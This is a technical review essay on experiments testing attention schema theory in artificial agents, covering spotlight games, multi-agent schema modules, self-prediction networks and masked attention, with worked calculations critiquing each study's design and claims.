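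An experiment could separate the two possibilities by shifting the square a few columns to the right mid-game. If the agent uses the square to locate its spotlight, it will act as if the spotlight were too far to the right and steer it left. If it uses the square to locate the ball, it will steer the spotlight right, towards where the ball seems to be. Piefke and colleagues used random moves, which show that the square matters but not which of these errors the agent makes.

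The lack of memory also makes it hard to compare the two studies. The 2021 agent had a memory of ten frames and still did badly without a schema, so a need for memory cannot fully explain that result. But its memory contained images rather than moves, its network was much smaller, and it learned by a different method. Nobody has varied memory and schema separately in the same agent. Piefke and colleagues suggest doing so, and mention that a recurrent network, which passes some of its own activity on to the next step, might develop a memory without any external array. If such an agent tracked the ball perfectly but let the square drift, researchers would need to check whether its internal activity now contained the spotlight's position. If the agent received its own last few moves as input and no longer needed the square, that would show that the square had been a substitute for a record of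 those moves.

Network size needs a similar test, and Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) provide a method in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*. They trained agents of several sizes to find a goal on a 13 × 13 grid, with and without a visible path on the ground, and looked for cases where a small agent with the path did at least as well as a larger one without it. For example, a simple agent with 16 weights per action and a view of the shortest path collected more reward than one with 64 weights per action and no path. In this case, the path saved at most 48 weights per action. Neither spotlight study can show how large a network must be to do without the second array, but the same comparison in the catch game would.

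Martin and colleagues also found that some agents benefited from marks that recorded nothing about the agents, such as a randomly generated path or geometric landmarks. A visible marker can therefore make a task easier to learn for reasons unrelated to self-modelling. For the catch game, this suggests adding an agent that trains from the start with a randomly moving square. Piefke and colleagues randomised the square only after training, so they did not measure how much an agent could gain from a marker that only shows the row.

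### What should count as an attention schema?

Piefke and colleagues say that the second array contains an attention schema if it contains information about the state of attention. They base this on a definition of the body schema. A decoding test can check whether an array meets this definition, but the definition is too broad. The decoding network found the spotlight about as often from the image (60%) as from the second array (61%), so by this definition the visual field also contains an attention schema. An array with a randomly moving square does too. Even the paddle would qualify, because a good player keeps it near the ball's column, and the spotlight is on the ball.

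A decoding test also shows only what an outside observer, in Virgo and colleagues' sense, can extract. The separately trained network may pick up patterns that the agent never uses.

The experiment provides stronger evidence than the definition requires. Learning increased the array's information about the spotlight, and disrupting the agent's moves for the square made the agent worse at controlling the spotlight. A stricter definition could require both, and count as a schema only information about attention that the system itself maintains and uses to control attention. The image would not qualify, because the program draws it, and neither would the random square. The learned square would qualify if it tracks the spotlight and not just the ball.

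This is close to the simplified model that Graziano and Webb describe, although the learned square may not be simplified in their sense. The body schema leaves out detail but is normally right about where the hand is, whereas the square represents only the spotlight's position and often leaves it uncertain. This imprecise estimate is still good enough when combined with the image.

Other definitions require more. Wilterson and Graziano include a predictive part as well as a descriptive one. Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues (2026), in *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness*, say a schema in an AI system should represent what has priority now, how the system's priorities change over time, and how they will affect later processing. They also cite a widely used list of possible indicators of consciousness in AI, which includes "a predictive model representing and enabling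 control over the current state of attention". The learned square arguably represents the current state and enables control. But the experiment did not test for prediction, since the decoding network's only task was to find the spotlight's present position.

### Later work with a single agent

No later study appears to have repeated the spotlight experiment with a single agent, either to check the result with more training runs or to try the unstructured resource that Piefke and colleagues planned as their next step. An unstructured resource would be a stricter test of emergence. Their agent began with a square that had the same size, starting position and three moves as its spotlight, so it had to learn how to use a nearly finished schema. If it began with a set of blank units instead, it would also have to develop its own format for representing attention.

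Some later papers also misdescribe the result. Normandale and colleagues list both spotlight studies among the evidence that attention schemas improve performance in cooperative tasks, but the agent played alone in both. The studies with several agents use transformer-style attention instead of a spotlight. In Farrell and colleagues' experiments, for example, one agent has to judge what another is attending to, and the schema is an agent's learned ability to predict its own attention.

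## Connecting a schema to transformer-style attention in cooperating agents

In both spotlight games, the schema clearly had to represent the spotlight's position. With key-value attention, the designer has to decide what the schema should read and what it should be able to change. In 2023, Dianbo Liu, Samuele Bolotta and colleagues compared several options in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*. They also replaced the single agent with teams of agents that share a reward.

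Liu and colleagues used teams of agents to test whether an attention schema improves coordination as well as agents' control of their own attention. They reasoned that if a brain uses the same machinery to model its own attention and other people's, a schema should help agents with both.

### Five arrangements of attention and memory

Each agent sees an image of the area around it, which the program cuts into patches. Every patch has a key and a value, as in a transformer, but there is only one query, the average of all the patches. Liu and colleagues chose the average so that the whole view would influence where the agent attends. This query contains only the present view, so attention alone can't take account of what the agent saw a moment ago. If a pursuer has just moved out of sight on the left, the agent attends to the image as if the pursuer had never been there.

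The other component, which they call the internal control module, does have a memory. It is a gated recurrent unit, a common type of recurrent network. At each step, it mixes its previous state h(t−1) with a candidate n(t) for the new state, which it computes from the latest input and part of the previous state:

h(t) = (1 − z(t)) n(t) + z(t) h(t−1)

The gate z lies between 0 and 1, and the network learns when to raise or lower it. Suppose one number in the state is 0.5, the candidate is −0.3 and z is 0.9. The new value is then 0.1 × (−0.3) + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.42, so the module mostly keeps the old value.

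Liu and colleagues adapted five ways of connecting attention to this module from a diagram by Graziano and Webb. In each, a policy network chooses the agent's moves from what the other components pass to it.

| Arrangement | What attention reads | What the module reads | What the policy network receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No module | The view | – | Attention's output |
| Module first | The module's output | The view | Attention's output |
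| Attention first | The view | Attention's output | The module's output |
| Parallel | The view | The view | Both outputs |
| Attention schema | The view, with the module switching patches off | Attention's output | Attention's output |

The paper is inconsistent about the parallel arrangement. In one passage attention reads the module's output there too, which would not be parallel.

Only the last arrangement lets the module regulate attention, and Liu and colleagues treat it as their version of AST. Every module has the same design, and they trained every agent with PPO, the method that Piefke and colleagues used. But an agent with no module also has no memory and a smaller network, so it could do worse for either reason. The attention-first agent is a better comparison because it has the same kind of memory, and its policy network receives the memory's contents directly. In the schema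 agent, memory can affect the next move only by changing what attention lets through. If the schema agent still does better, memory alone can't explain the difference.

### Predicting attention

In the schema arrangement, the module reads attention's output and updates its state. It uses that state to predict the final output of attention and to produce a mask that switches off some of the attention scores.

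The prediction adds an auxiliary loss to training, the squared difference between the predicted and actual output. If the output is (0.5, 0.3) and the module predicts (0.2, 0.7), the loss is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25. Liu and colleagues call this a contrastive loss, but that term normally refers to an objective that also penalises a prediction for matching wrong examples, such as attention's output at some other moment.

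The name of the loss matters because a squared error can shrink either when the module predicts better or when attention becomes easier to predict. An attention output that never changed would bring the error to zero. The game's rewards work against this, since an agent that always receives the same signal cannot avoid anything. But the loss could still push attention towards simpler patterns, much as self-prediction simplified the networks in Premakumar and colleagues' experiments. A contrastive loss would discourage a constant output, which makes right and wrong examples look the same. The paper doesn't specify whether the prediction error adjusts attention itself or only the module.

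The module also predicts the mixture of values that attention produces, rather than attention itself, meaning the scores that set the mixture. In the small example from the introduction, scores of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 on the values 10, 20 and 30 gave an output of about 14.2. Scores of 0.79, 0 and 0.21 give the same output, even though the second item no longer has any influence. A module could therefore predict the output perfectly and be wrong about where attention was. Such coincidences are rarer with real values, which are long lists of numbers. But the output still combines information about attention with information about the things attended to, which AST keeps separate, so a module could do well by learning a lot about ghosts and little about attention.

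The prediction takes more or less foresight depending on timing, which the formulas don't specify. If the module reads attention's output before masking and predicts the output after masking at the same step, it mostly has to compute the effect of its own mask. If it reads only the outputs of earlier steps, it has to predict attention's next output, which is much closer to a predictive model in Graziano's sense.

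### Switching patches off

The mask assigns each attention score a 1 if it is kept and a 0 if it is excluded. Two small networks produce the mask from the module's state. For each score, one network, modelled on a neural activator, outputs a number *a* in favour of keeping it, and the other, modelled on a suppressor, outputs a number *s* against keeping it.

The obvious rule would be to keep a score whenever a is larger than s. But a network can't easily learn through such a rule, because a small change in its weights usually leaves every 0 and 1 as it was, and training gets no hint about which direction would help. The Gumbel-softmax is a standard way round this. It adds random noise, g₁ and g₂, to the two numbers and computes

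m = e^((a + g₁)/τ) / (e^((a + g₁)/τ) + e^((s + g₂)/τ))

where τ is a setting called the temperature. When τ is small, m is nearly always close to 0 or 1, but it still changes smoothly with a and s, so training can adjust both. A program can round m when it applies the mask and use the smooth version to compute the training signal. The noise follows a distribution that makes the chance of keeping the score exactly eᵃ/(eᵃ + eˢ). If a is 2 and s is 1, for example, the score stays on 73% of the time. The randomness also means that the agent occasionally tries a mask it would not otherwise have used.

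Liu and colleagues then multiply each attention score by its entry in the mask. For example, if four patches have scores of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 and the mask is (0, 1, 1, 0), the module is switching off the patches with the highest and lowest scores. The result depends on whether the multiplication comes before or after the softmax.

After the softmax, the scores become 0, 0.3, 0.15 and 0. They add up to only 0.45, so the policy network receives a signal that is weaker as well as more selective. Dividing each score by 0.45 would restore the total to 1, giving 0, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. To hide part of their input, ordinary transformers get the same result by replacing the unwanted matches with minus infinity before the softmax. Since e to the power of minus infinity is zero, those items get no weight.

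Multiplying a match by zero before the softmax has a different effect, because a match of 0 still contributes e⁰ = 1 and is not necessarily low. The four scores could have come from matches of 2.30, 1.79, 1.10 and 0, or from 0, −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30, since adding the same constant to every match doesn't change the softmax's output. The same mask would affect these two sets differently.

| Where the mask acts | Resulting scores | Total |
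|---|---|---|
| After the softmax | 0, 0.30, 0.15, 0 | 0.45 |
| After the softmax, then rescaled | 0, 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 1 |
| Before the softmax, matches from 2.30 down to 0 | 0.09, 0.55, 0.27, 0.09 | 1 |
| Before the softmax, matches from 0 down to −2.30 | 0.34, 0.21, 0.10, 0.34 | 1 |

In the last row, the two patches that the module was supposed to suppress have the most influence. A module could still learn to use a mask like this, but the mask would not be an on-off switch.

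Liu and colleagues do not state the order, and the paper links to no code. They describe attention's output as a sum of the values weighted by the attention scores, which is true only of the scores after the softmax, and they don't mention rescaling. The first row is therefore the most likely reading. On that reading, the module can remove a patch but can't raise the score of any other. If attention gives a dangerous patch a score of 0.05, the module can make it stand out only by removing all the others, which leaves the policy network with a twentieth of the usual signal. If the module removes every patch, the agent sees nothing for a step. In a brain, suppressing one signal is supposed to help its competitors, and the rescaled version is the closest to that of the four calculations.

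### Ghosts and mazes

In the main game, GhostRun, several agents each see only part of a flat world. Ghosts wander at random among fixed trees and obstacles. At every step, each agent loses a point for every ghost in the team's combined view, plus one point for the step itself. If one agent sees two ghosts and another sees a third, every agent loses four points. In the other game, MazeCleaners, two agents clean a maze of 13 × 13 squares and share a reward for each part they clean. Agents in both games move up, down, left or right.

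Liu and colleagues trained each arrangement in GhostRun ten times, each with a different random seed, and compared rewards over the last 100 of 1,000 episodes. They tested the trained agents in the original environment and, as an out-of-distribution test, in an altered one. The schema arrangement did best in both. In a further test, they made the game steadily harder by adding a ghost every 50 episodes, and all the agents' rewards fell. In MazeCleaners, where the out-of-distribution test started the agents in random places, the schema arrangement again did best.

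Liu and colleagues plot these results but give no numbers for the differences in the text. In the body of the paper, they write that the schema arrangement "shows marginal advantages over other hypotheses" and call the results preliminary. In the abstract, they also use the word "preliminary", but they write that the schema agents "achieve the best performance" and that the experiments suggest a model of attention can "enhance their social intelligence".

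A marginal advantage over ten runs is weak evidence. If two arrangements vary by similar amounts between runs, their averages have to differ by about 0.9 standard deviations, which is more than marginal, to pass the usual 5% threshold. If all five arrangements were equally good, the schema arrangement would still come first one time in five. Winning several tests makes luck less likely, but the two GhostRun tests used the same trained agents, so they are not independent. MazeCleaners is the more valuable confirmation because it is a different game with separately trained agents.

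The paper later appeared at a NeurIPS 2023 workshop, with Zahra Sheikhbahaee as an additional author. That version's abstract still describes the results as preliminary, and no fuller version seems to have followed. Work on single transformers, such as *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)* (2025), continued the idea of a module that models and regulates key-value attention.

### Taking the schema agent apart

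Liu and colleagues also built four variants of the schema agent, which give better evidence about why it might work than the comparison of the five arrangements does.

In one variant without a mask, the module learns to predict attention's output but can't change anything. The full schema agent did better than this variant in GhostRun, so the prediction objective alone probably does not explain its advantage.

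Two other variants apply the mask elsewhere. In one, it acts on the agent's possible moves, so the module can rule out going left, for instance. In the other, it acts on attention's output, after the values have been mixed. The module can then remove one of the numbers in that output, which may carry some feature of the scene, but it can't exclude one place in the image and keep the rest. Both variants did worse than the version that masks the scores. AST would predict this result, since these agents also have a memory, a prediction objective and a mask, but differ in what the mask controls.

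The last variant complicates this. Its policy network receives the module's prediction of attention's output instead of the output itself. Liu and colleagues report that this variant and the full schema agent gave the best results, so the prediction must have contained most of what the agent needed to play. But the rewards train the prediction directly, so it may have become a summary of the game instead of a model of attention. The variant also gives the policy network access to the module's memory, as in the attention-first arrangement.

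The experiments show that predicting attention without controlling it is not enough, but they don't show whether control needs the prediction. The most important missing comparison for the control claim is an agent whose module has a memory and masks the attention scores but is not trained to predict attention. If this agent did as well as the full schema agent, the benefit would come from the masking. If it did worse, that would be good evidence that modelling attention helps to control it, provided that predicting some other part of the network's activity did not help just as much.

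Liu and colleagues describe the module as an ordinary recurrent network that is still far from a rich and coherent model of attention.

### Did the agents model each other's attention?

Higher team rewards do not by themselves show better coordination. In GhostRun, an agent helps the team mainly by keeping ghosts out of its own view, which it can do without considering its teammates. The ghosts move at random, so the agents don't need to surround them, distract them or warn one another. A schema that improves each agent's attention would raise the team's reward even if it had no social use, so GhostRun mostly tests the control claim.

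MazeCleaners leaves more room for coordination, because two agents waste time if they go down the same corridor. An agent that can predict where its partner will go might find it easier to divide up the maze, but heading for whatever is still dirty might also be enough. Measuring how often the agents duplicated each other's work would have helped to show whether the schema improved their teamwork or only their individual cleaning.

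No measure in either game tested whether an agent represented its partner's attention. In their discussion, Liu and colleagues leave to future work whether the module can represent and predict the attention of others. They also write that the schema "helps coordination across agents", but the rewards cannot establish this. Normandale and colleagues make the stronger claim that findings from multi-agent and control settings demonstrate that modelling one's own attention enables "improved cooperation in artificial agents". A safer claim for GhostRun and MazeCleaners is that agents with a schema earned slightly more in games they played as a team.

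A newer experiment shows how misleading team reward can be. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) designed a game in which two agents have to pick the same card out of five without communicating. They have seven steps to deliberate, then choose privately, and score 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. Two agents that train together can get a perfect score without modeling each other, by settling on a rule such as always picking green. The rule fails when one of them plays with an agent that learned to pick purple in separate training.

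Benintendi and colleagues therefore paired agents from separate training runs. Their method, MATE, gives each agent a map of where its partner was attending one step earlier. During training, they also shuffle the positions and colours of the cards separately for each agent, so that fixed rules stop working. An auxiliary loss trains each agent to attend to the objects its partner will attend to, with less weight on those the partner will reach later. With a discount of 0.9 per step, a card the partner is attending to now has a weight of 1, and a card it will first attend to in three steps has a weight of 0.73. Rescaling these weights to add up to 1 gives targets of 0.58 and 0.42.

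| Training method in the card game | Score with the training partner | Score with a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Near perfect | Chance |
| Reward for attending to the same places | Perfect | Chance |
| Shuffled cards only | Chance | Chance |
| MATE | 0.872 | 0.823 |
| MATE without shuffled cards | Perfect | Chance |
| MATE without the partner's attention map | Chance | Chance |

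The method in the second row comes from a 2021 paper by Lee and colleagues on joint attention, and Liu and colleagues describe their own schema as a decentralised way of pursuing the same goal. Lee and colleagues' method rewards agents for having similar attention maps. In the card game, its agents coordinated perfectly with their training partners but did no better than chance (0.2) with anyone else. Agents that trained together can therefore have similar attention maps without being able to coordinate with new partners.

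The last row shows that the advantage disappears without the partner's attention map, so it depended on information about the partner's attention. This kind of evidence is missing for GhostRun and MazeCleaners. The map alone wasn't sufficient, because agents that had it but trained without the auxiliary loss also stayed at chance. The advantage carried over to two harder games, although it was less certain in one of them, a cooking game in which only one agent knows the recipe. In that game, MATE averaged 132 points with strangers (standard error 3), against 125 for the best rival (standard error 14).

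MATE doesn't test AST, though, because the program gives each agent its partner's attention map, much as the 2021 spotlight game gave the agent its own, and the agent has no separate model of its own attention. A natural test of AST's social claim is to train a network to predict an agent's attention from what that agent sees, then apply the network to what a partner sees. Some multi-agent designs already do roughly this and use the result to adjust the agent's own attention. To connect this test to the schema agent, researchers could freeze the agent's trained internal control module, train a small added network to predict a partner's attention from it, and check whether that network learns faster than one using an attention-first agent's module. They could then pair agents from separate training runs to see whether this helps them cooperate. Farrell and colleagues tested the social claim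 more directly, by training one network to judge the attention of another.

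## Testing whether a schema makes an agent easier to predict and to work with

A model of its own attention could make an agent a better partner in two ways. The agent might use what it has learned about itself to predict its partner better. Or learning to predict itself might change the agent in ways that make it easier for its partner to predict. Farrell and colleagues point out that research on social understanding has concentrated almost entirely on how people read others and has neglected what makes a person easy to read. They expected the second effect because of an experiment on networks that had no attention schema.

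### Networks that predict their own activity

In *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems* (2024), Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues trained networks to classify images or text while also predicting the activity of some of their own units. They reasoned that a network can reduce its prediction errors by learning to predict better or by simplifying the activity it has to predict.

Their simplest network classified handwritten digits. It had one hidden layer, of between 64 and 512 units, between the image and the output. Such a network normally has ten output units, one for each digit. Premakumar and colleagues added one more for every hidden unit, so the network with 512 hidden units had 522 outputs. Training minimised

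L = w_c L_c + (w_s / n) Σ (âᵢ − aᵢ)²

where L_c is the classification error, aᵢ is the activity of hidden unit i, âᵢ is the network's prediction of it, and n is the number of hidden units. The weights w_c and w_s set the balance between the two tasks.

Training can reduce the self-prediction error by changing either the predictions or the activities to bring them closer together, and the formula does not favour either change.

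The weight on self-prediction ranged from 1 to 50 in the digit networks. Premakumar and colleagues also used a larger network, ResNet18, which sorted small colour photographs into ten categories, and a small text network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. They trained every version ten times and compared it with the same network trained only to classify. Before measuring complexity, they removed the extra outputs so that the networks had identical structures.

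One measure of complexity was the spread of the weights in the final layer. A weight close to zero means that an input has little effect on a unit, so a narrower spread suggests a simpler network. The other measure was the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), which reflects how many adjustable parameters a network is effectively using. It depends on how quickly the set of good solutions shrinks as the permitted error shrinks. For example, if a model has two weights, u and v, and its error is u² + v², the settings with an error below ε form a disc of area πε. If the error were only u², v could take any value, and the good settings would form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε. The exponents of ε, 1 and ½, are the RLCTs of the two models, and the second is lower because only one of that model's two weights affects its error.

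The RLCT and the spread of the weights both fell in all three tasks when the network had to predict itself. The more self-prediction counted in training, the further the RLCT fell, except in a few networks that failed to learn. The spread of the weights changed less regularly, and in the networks trained on photographs it did not shrink steadily as self-prediction counted for more. The paper shows these differences in graphs, without a table of values. The RLCT values are also only estimates. Premakumar and colleagues sampled weight settings close to the trained ones and chose the sampler's step size partly by looking at the resulting curves.

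Simpler networks did not classify much better. Accuracy hardly changed on the digits, did not improve on the photographs, and rose slightly on the film reviews. With a self-prediction weight of 20 or 50, the digit networks with 64 or 128 hidden units no longer learned the digits properly, and their RLCT estimates became meaningless.

### Simplification without much self-modelling

In the digit network, the output layer receives the same activities it has to predict. It could predict them perfectly by copying, with a weight of 1 from each hidden unit to its own prediction and 0 from all the others. In a post about the paper, *Self-prediction acts as an emergent regularizer*, the researchers report that the weights moved towards the copying solution but never reached it.

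A near-copy is still far from an attention schema, which is supposed to leave out most of the detail. Producing a near-copy also requires no foresight. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) similarly distinguishes predicting a network's current internal state, as Premakumar and colleagues' networks do, from predicting what would happen if part of the network were changed. The second task is closer to the predictive part of a schema.

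A reader of the post suggested that a network might become simpler without modelling itself. It could always predict zero, while training shrank the real activities to match. The self-prediction error |a − â|² would then reduce to |a|², a standard penalty on large activities. The researchers replied that their objective does more than shrink the activities, because its effect depends on how the activities vary together, but they agreed that a direct comparison was needed.

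One of their results already counts against the simplest version of the reader's account, in which all the hidden activities shrink equally. If the activities shrank to a tenth of their size, the final layer would need weights ten times as large to classify with the same confidence. The spread of those weights would then increase, but in these experiments it decreased. Comparing self-prediction with a penalty on activity would still be useful, since some milder penalty might have the same effects.

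A second reader suspected that even the smallest networks were too large for their tasks, and that self-prediction merely used up capacity that would otherwise have gone into overfitting. That would fit the failures in the small networks, which had less capacity to spare. The reader also noted that the paper doesn't report how accurate the self-predictions were, and suggested simpler targets, such as a layer's average activity. Such a summary would be more like a schema than a copy of every unit is.

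Premakumar and colleagues suggest that a network simplified in this way should be easier for others to predict. The post extends this to human overseers and presents self-modelling as a possible way to make AI systems safer. But the experiments included no second network and did not test whether anyone found the simplified networks more predictable. Normandale and colleagues cite the work as showing that models with an attention schema are better at predicting others and adapt to become more predictable themselves, but the networks had no attention schema and the experiments tested neither ability.

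### Real and shuffled records of attention

Farrell and colleagues tested both abilities in a paper first titled *Improving How Agents Cooperate* (2024). Two of its three authors, Kirsten Ziman and Graziano, had also worked on the self-prediction experiment, so the two studies do not come from independent groups. The new networks had to predict their attention specifically. They used a version of the predict-and-mask design from *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, in which a recurrent module predicts attention and switches off some of the attention scores.

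The test is based on an earlier experiment in which Ziman and colleagues had people watch a spotlight move around a picture. Sometimes the spotlight followed a person's recorded eye movements, and sometimes it visited the same places in random order. People could tell the difference more often than chance, so they must have some knowledge of how attention normally moves.

In the version for networks, one network is the sender and another is the receiver. The sender first learns to sort photographs into two categories, such as golf balls and garbage trucks. Farrell and colleagues trained some senders with a schema and some without. For those with a schema, training gave the classification error a weight of 0.95 and the error in predicting attention a weight of 0.05. Each network learned from 1,912 pictures and then classified another 730 while the program recorded its attention.

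The record is a table of attention scores. The network divides each picture into 256 patches and adds one extra item that gathers information for the final decision. Each of its six attention heads, which are separate copies of key-value attention, produces 257 × 257 scores, one for every pair of items. Farrell and colleagues took the scores from three heads and trimmed them to 256 × 256 × 3, the dimensions of a colour picture. If the sender had a schema, they recorded the scores that remained after its mask had switched some off. They then made a shuffled copy of every record, which gave 1,460 records per sender.

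Like the sender, the receiver first learns to classify photographs, with or without a schema, but its photographs come from different categories. Farrell and colleagues then freeze all but the last two layers of the network and retrain those two to sort attention records into real and shuffled. The receiver trains on 1,314 records and is tested on another 146. It never sees the pictures that the sender was looking at.

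Each combination of sender and receiver produced 27 accuracy scores, from three receivers in each of nine repetitions. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| | Receiver with a schema | Receiver without a schema | Gain from the receiver's schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender with a schema | 80.9% | 70.6% | 10.3 points |
| Sender without a schema | 54.6% | 52.8% | 1.8 points |
| Gain from the sender's schema | 26.3 points | 17.8 points | |

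The sender's schema matters far more than the receiver's. Receivers with and without a schema found it nearly impossible to judge records from senders that lacked one. Farrell and colleagues report that both effects are statistically significant. They also report a significant interaction (p = 0.027), meaning that each schema helps more when the other is present.

Scores varied a great deal between networks. When both networks had a schema, the standard error of 2.4 points implies that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 12 points, nearly four times what chance alone would produce in a test of 146 records. The 27 scores may also be less independent than the statistics assume, because scores from the same repetition may share networks. That could matter for the interaction, but hardly for a sender effect of around 20 points.

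### What the receiver's schema contributes

Farrell and colleagues conclude that a schema makes an agent better at judging the attention of others. The table supports this only when the others also have a schema. When the senders have no schema, the gain is 1.8 points with a standard error of about 1.7, so it could easily be chance. The significant overall effect averages this gain with the clear gain for senders that have a schema.

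A receiver's schema may still help it read ordinary networks. Both kinds of receiver were barely above chance with those records, so the records may have contained too little that a retrained pair of layers could use. An easier version of the task, in which some receivers did well with ordinary senders, would be a fairer test.

AST's social claim would require the receivers to use their schemas to represent another network's attention, and it is also uncertain that they did. The receiver was given the sender's attention record as a picture, and its frozen module continued to model the receiver's own attention, now directed at that picture. The design did not feed the sender's attention into that module.

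The schema receivers' advantage might come from something more general, such as features useful for detecting disorder in a grid of numbers. Researchers could test this by retraining receivers to tell intact photographs from shuffled ones, or to spot shuffling in another kind of table. If the schema receivers also did better on these tasks, their advantage would have little to do with attention.

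### Does the mask explain the sender effect?

Farrell and colleagues interpret the sender effect as they did the earlier result on self-prediction. They think a network that has to predict its own attention makes that attention more regular, which makes it easier for others to judge. But the schema also has a mask, and they describe the final attention as "a sparser version of the original attention scores". Masked attention might be easier to judge because of its zeros, whether or not the network can predict them, though Farrell and colleagues do not propose this explanation.

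Suppose a control network's attention to four patches is 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24. Shuffling these numbers hardly changes the record. Now suppose another network has similar scores but a mask that switches off the second and fourth patches in nearly every picture, leaving 0.26, 0, 0.25 and 0. A random shuffle leaves both zeros in their usual places only one time in six. A receiver that has learned where the zeros belong will detect the shuffling the other five times, without knowing anything else about attention. With 16 scores, half of them switched off, a shuffle would leave every zero in its usual place only once in 12,870 times.

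The explanation requires the mask to be fairly consistent from picture to picture, as well as sparse. Shuffling moves the zeros without changing how many there are, so if the mask put them in unpredictable places each time, a shuffled record would look as normal as a real one. This consistency is plausible for a network that has only two categories to tell apart, since ignoring the same parts of every picture may do no harm.

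How well this works depends on how the scores were shuffled, which the paper doesn't make clear. Farrell and colleagues write that they permuted the last dimension of the array, which by their description holds the three attention heads, but also that this shuffled the scores within each head. If it only changed the order of the heads, one shuffle in six would leave the record unchanged, and even a perfect receiver would score about 92%. A mask could help in that case too, by giving each head a recognisable pattern of zeros.

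Language models provide good evidence that a mask can make attention much easier to read without any self-model. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) continued training existing models with a binary mask on the attention scores, using the same Gumbel-softmax method as the schema networks. The mask keeps the connection from item i to item j with probability σ(qᵢ·kⱼ), where σ converts the match between query and key into a number between 0 and 1. Training minimises the expected number of remaining connections while keeping the model's error in predicting text close to a set target.

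In GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, only 0.22% of the connections remained active, while the prediction error rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. In a model with 7 billion parameters, 0.44% remained. Draye and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of components that accounted for at least 90% of a model's preference for the right answer on particular tasks. In the masked models, these sets had up to four times fewer attention heads and up to a hundred times fewer connections between components. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for interpreting AI systems, lists readable attention patterns as the main benefit of sparse attention.

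The comparison with Farrell and colleagues' networks is not exact. The readers in Draye and colleagues' study were researchers, not other networks, and they used analysis tools to trace how a model reached an answer. Draye and colleagues also penalised every open connection. The description of the schema networks mentions no such penalty, but the self-prediction objective could have acted as one. A score that the mask has switched off is always zero, which is easy to predict, so a network can reduce its prediction error by switching off more scores. The reader of the post described the same shortcut for hidden activities.

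Self-prediction's possible influence on the schema networks depends on the scale of the prediction error. If the error is an average over attention scores that add up to 1 for each of 257 items, a network that predicted zero everywhere would have an average squared error of at most 1/257, or about 0.004. Multiplied by 0.05, that error adds at most about 0.0002 to the training objective, while the classification error of a network that is only guessing adds about 0.66. Self-prediction would then have had very little power to reshape attention, and the mask would be the more likely cause of the sender effect. If the error is a sum, or if the module predicts attention's output instead of its scores, self-prediction could have had much more influence. The published code should show which calculation is right.

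Training two more kinds of sender, one with only the mask and one with only self-prediction of attention, would separate the explanations.

| Sender | Expected accuracy if the mask explains the effect | Expected accuracy if self-prediction explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Mask and self-prediction (tested) | High | High |
| Mask only | High | Near chance |
| Self-prediction only | Near chance | High |
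| Neither (tested) | Near chance | Near chance |

The two causes might also depend on each other. If self-prediction makes the mask consistent, the results from both new senders would be hard to interpret. Testing a sender that has a mask but predicts some other part of its activity would then show whether the prediction has to be about attention.

Farrell and colleagues could partly answer this question without training new senders. They could rerun the trained schema networks and record their attention scores before the mask is applied. If receivers judged those records just as well, the mask's zeros could not be the reason for the higher accuracy. They could also set the smallest scores in the control networks' records to zero until those records were as sparse as the masked ones. If accuracy then rose from about 53% to about 71%, sparseness would be enough to explain the difference.

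None of these explanations shows how useful it is to be easy to judge in this sense. A network whose attention was identical for every picture would be the easiest sender to judge, because any shuffled record would stand out. But its attention would reveal nothing about what it was looking at or what it was going to do. The human experiment at least showed participants the picture under the spotlight. The network version could instead give a receiver one real record and two pictures and have it pick the picture the sender had been looking at, a task where regular but uninformative attention would not help.

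### What the control experiment rules out

The schema networks have extra layers, so they might do better at new tasks just because they are more complex. Farrell and colleagues checked this in two ways. The schema networks classified their original photographs no better than the control networks did (p = 0.73). In a second experiment, they again froze all but the last layers, but retrained those layers on a different pair of picture categories instead of attention records. The schema made no significant difference either (p = 0.46).

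This is reasonable evidence against the idea that a schema network is better at everything, or better at learning any second task. The results would be hard to reconcile with a gain of ten points on new photographs, but not with a small gain. If the true difference were equal to the observed one, an experiment of this size would detect it only about one time in nine.

The control experiment provides little evidence about the larger effect. It tested how well a network learns a second task, which receivers do but senders don't. A sender continues classifying photographs while the program records its attention, and its extra layers could change that record a great deal without changing its accuracy. The control experiment therefore doesn't rule out the sparseness explanation. It also doesn't rule out that the receivers were better at detecting disorder of any kind, since neither of the two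 photograph tasks involved shuffling.

The equal accuracy on photographs also does not support AST's control claim, but telling a golf ball from a garbage truck may not require much control of attention.

### Colouring a picture together

The third experiment was a cooperative game. Two networks look at the same picture and colour in its pixels over a series of turns. On each turn, both choose any number of pixels. They can see which pixels each of them has coloured before, but not what the other is choosing now. Both receive the same reward for the turn:

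R = 0.5 × new pixels / (1 + 1.7 × overlapping pixels)

If they colour 100 new pixels and 10 of their choices overlap, the reward is 50/18, or about 2.8. With 5 overlaps it is 50/9.5, or about 5.3, so halving the overlap almost doubles the reward. To earn as much with 10 overlaps, they would have to colour about 190 new pixels.

Farrell and colleagues trained three kinds of team with reinforcement learning, 15 times each. The scores are averages over all of training, so they reflect how fast a team learned as well as how good it became.

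| Team | Average reward | Average overlap (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| Both with a schema | 2.04 | 54.5 |
| One with a schema | 1.91 | 54.9 |
| Neither with a schema | 1.76 | 57.8 |

Teams with two schemas earned 16% more reward than teams with none and had 6% less overlap. The overlap is so large that the 1 in the formula hardly matters, and the reward is roughly proportional to new pixels divided by overlapping ones. A 6% reduction in overlap would therefore raise the reward by about 6%. If these averages are typical of individual turns, most of the remaining gain must come from colouring more new pixels. The second schema in a team raised the reward by nearly as much as the first, but barely reduced the overlap further, from 54.9 to 54.5.

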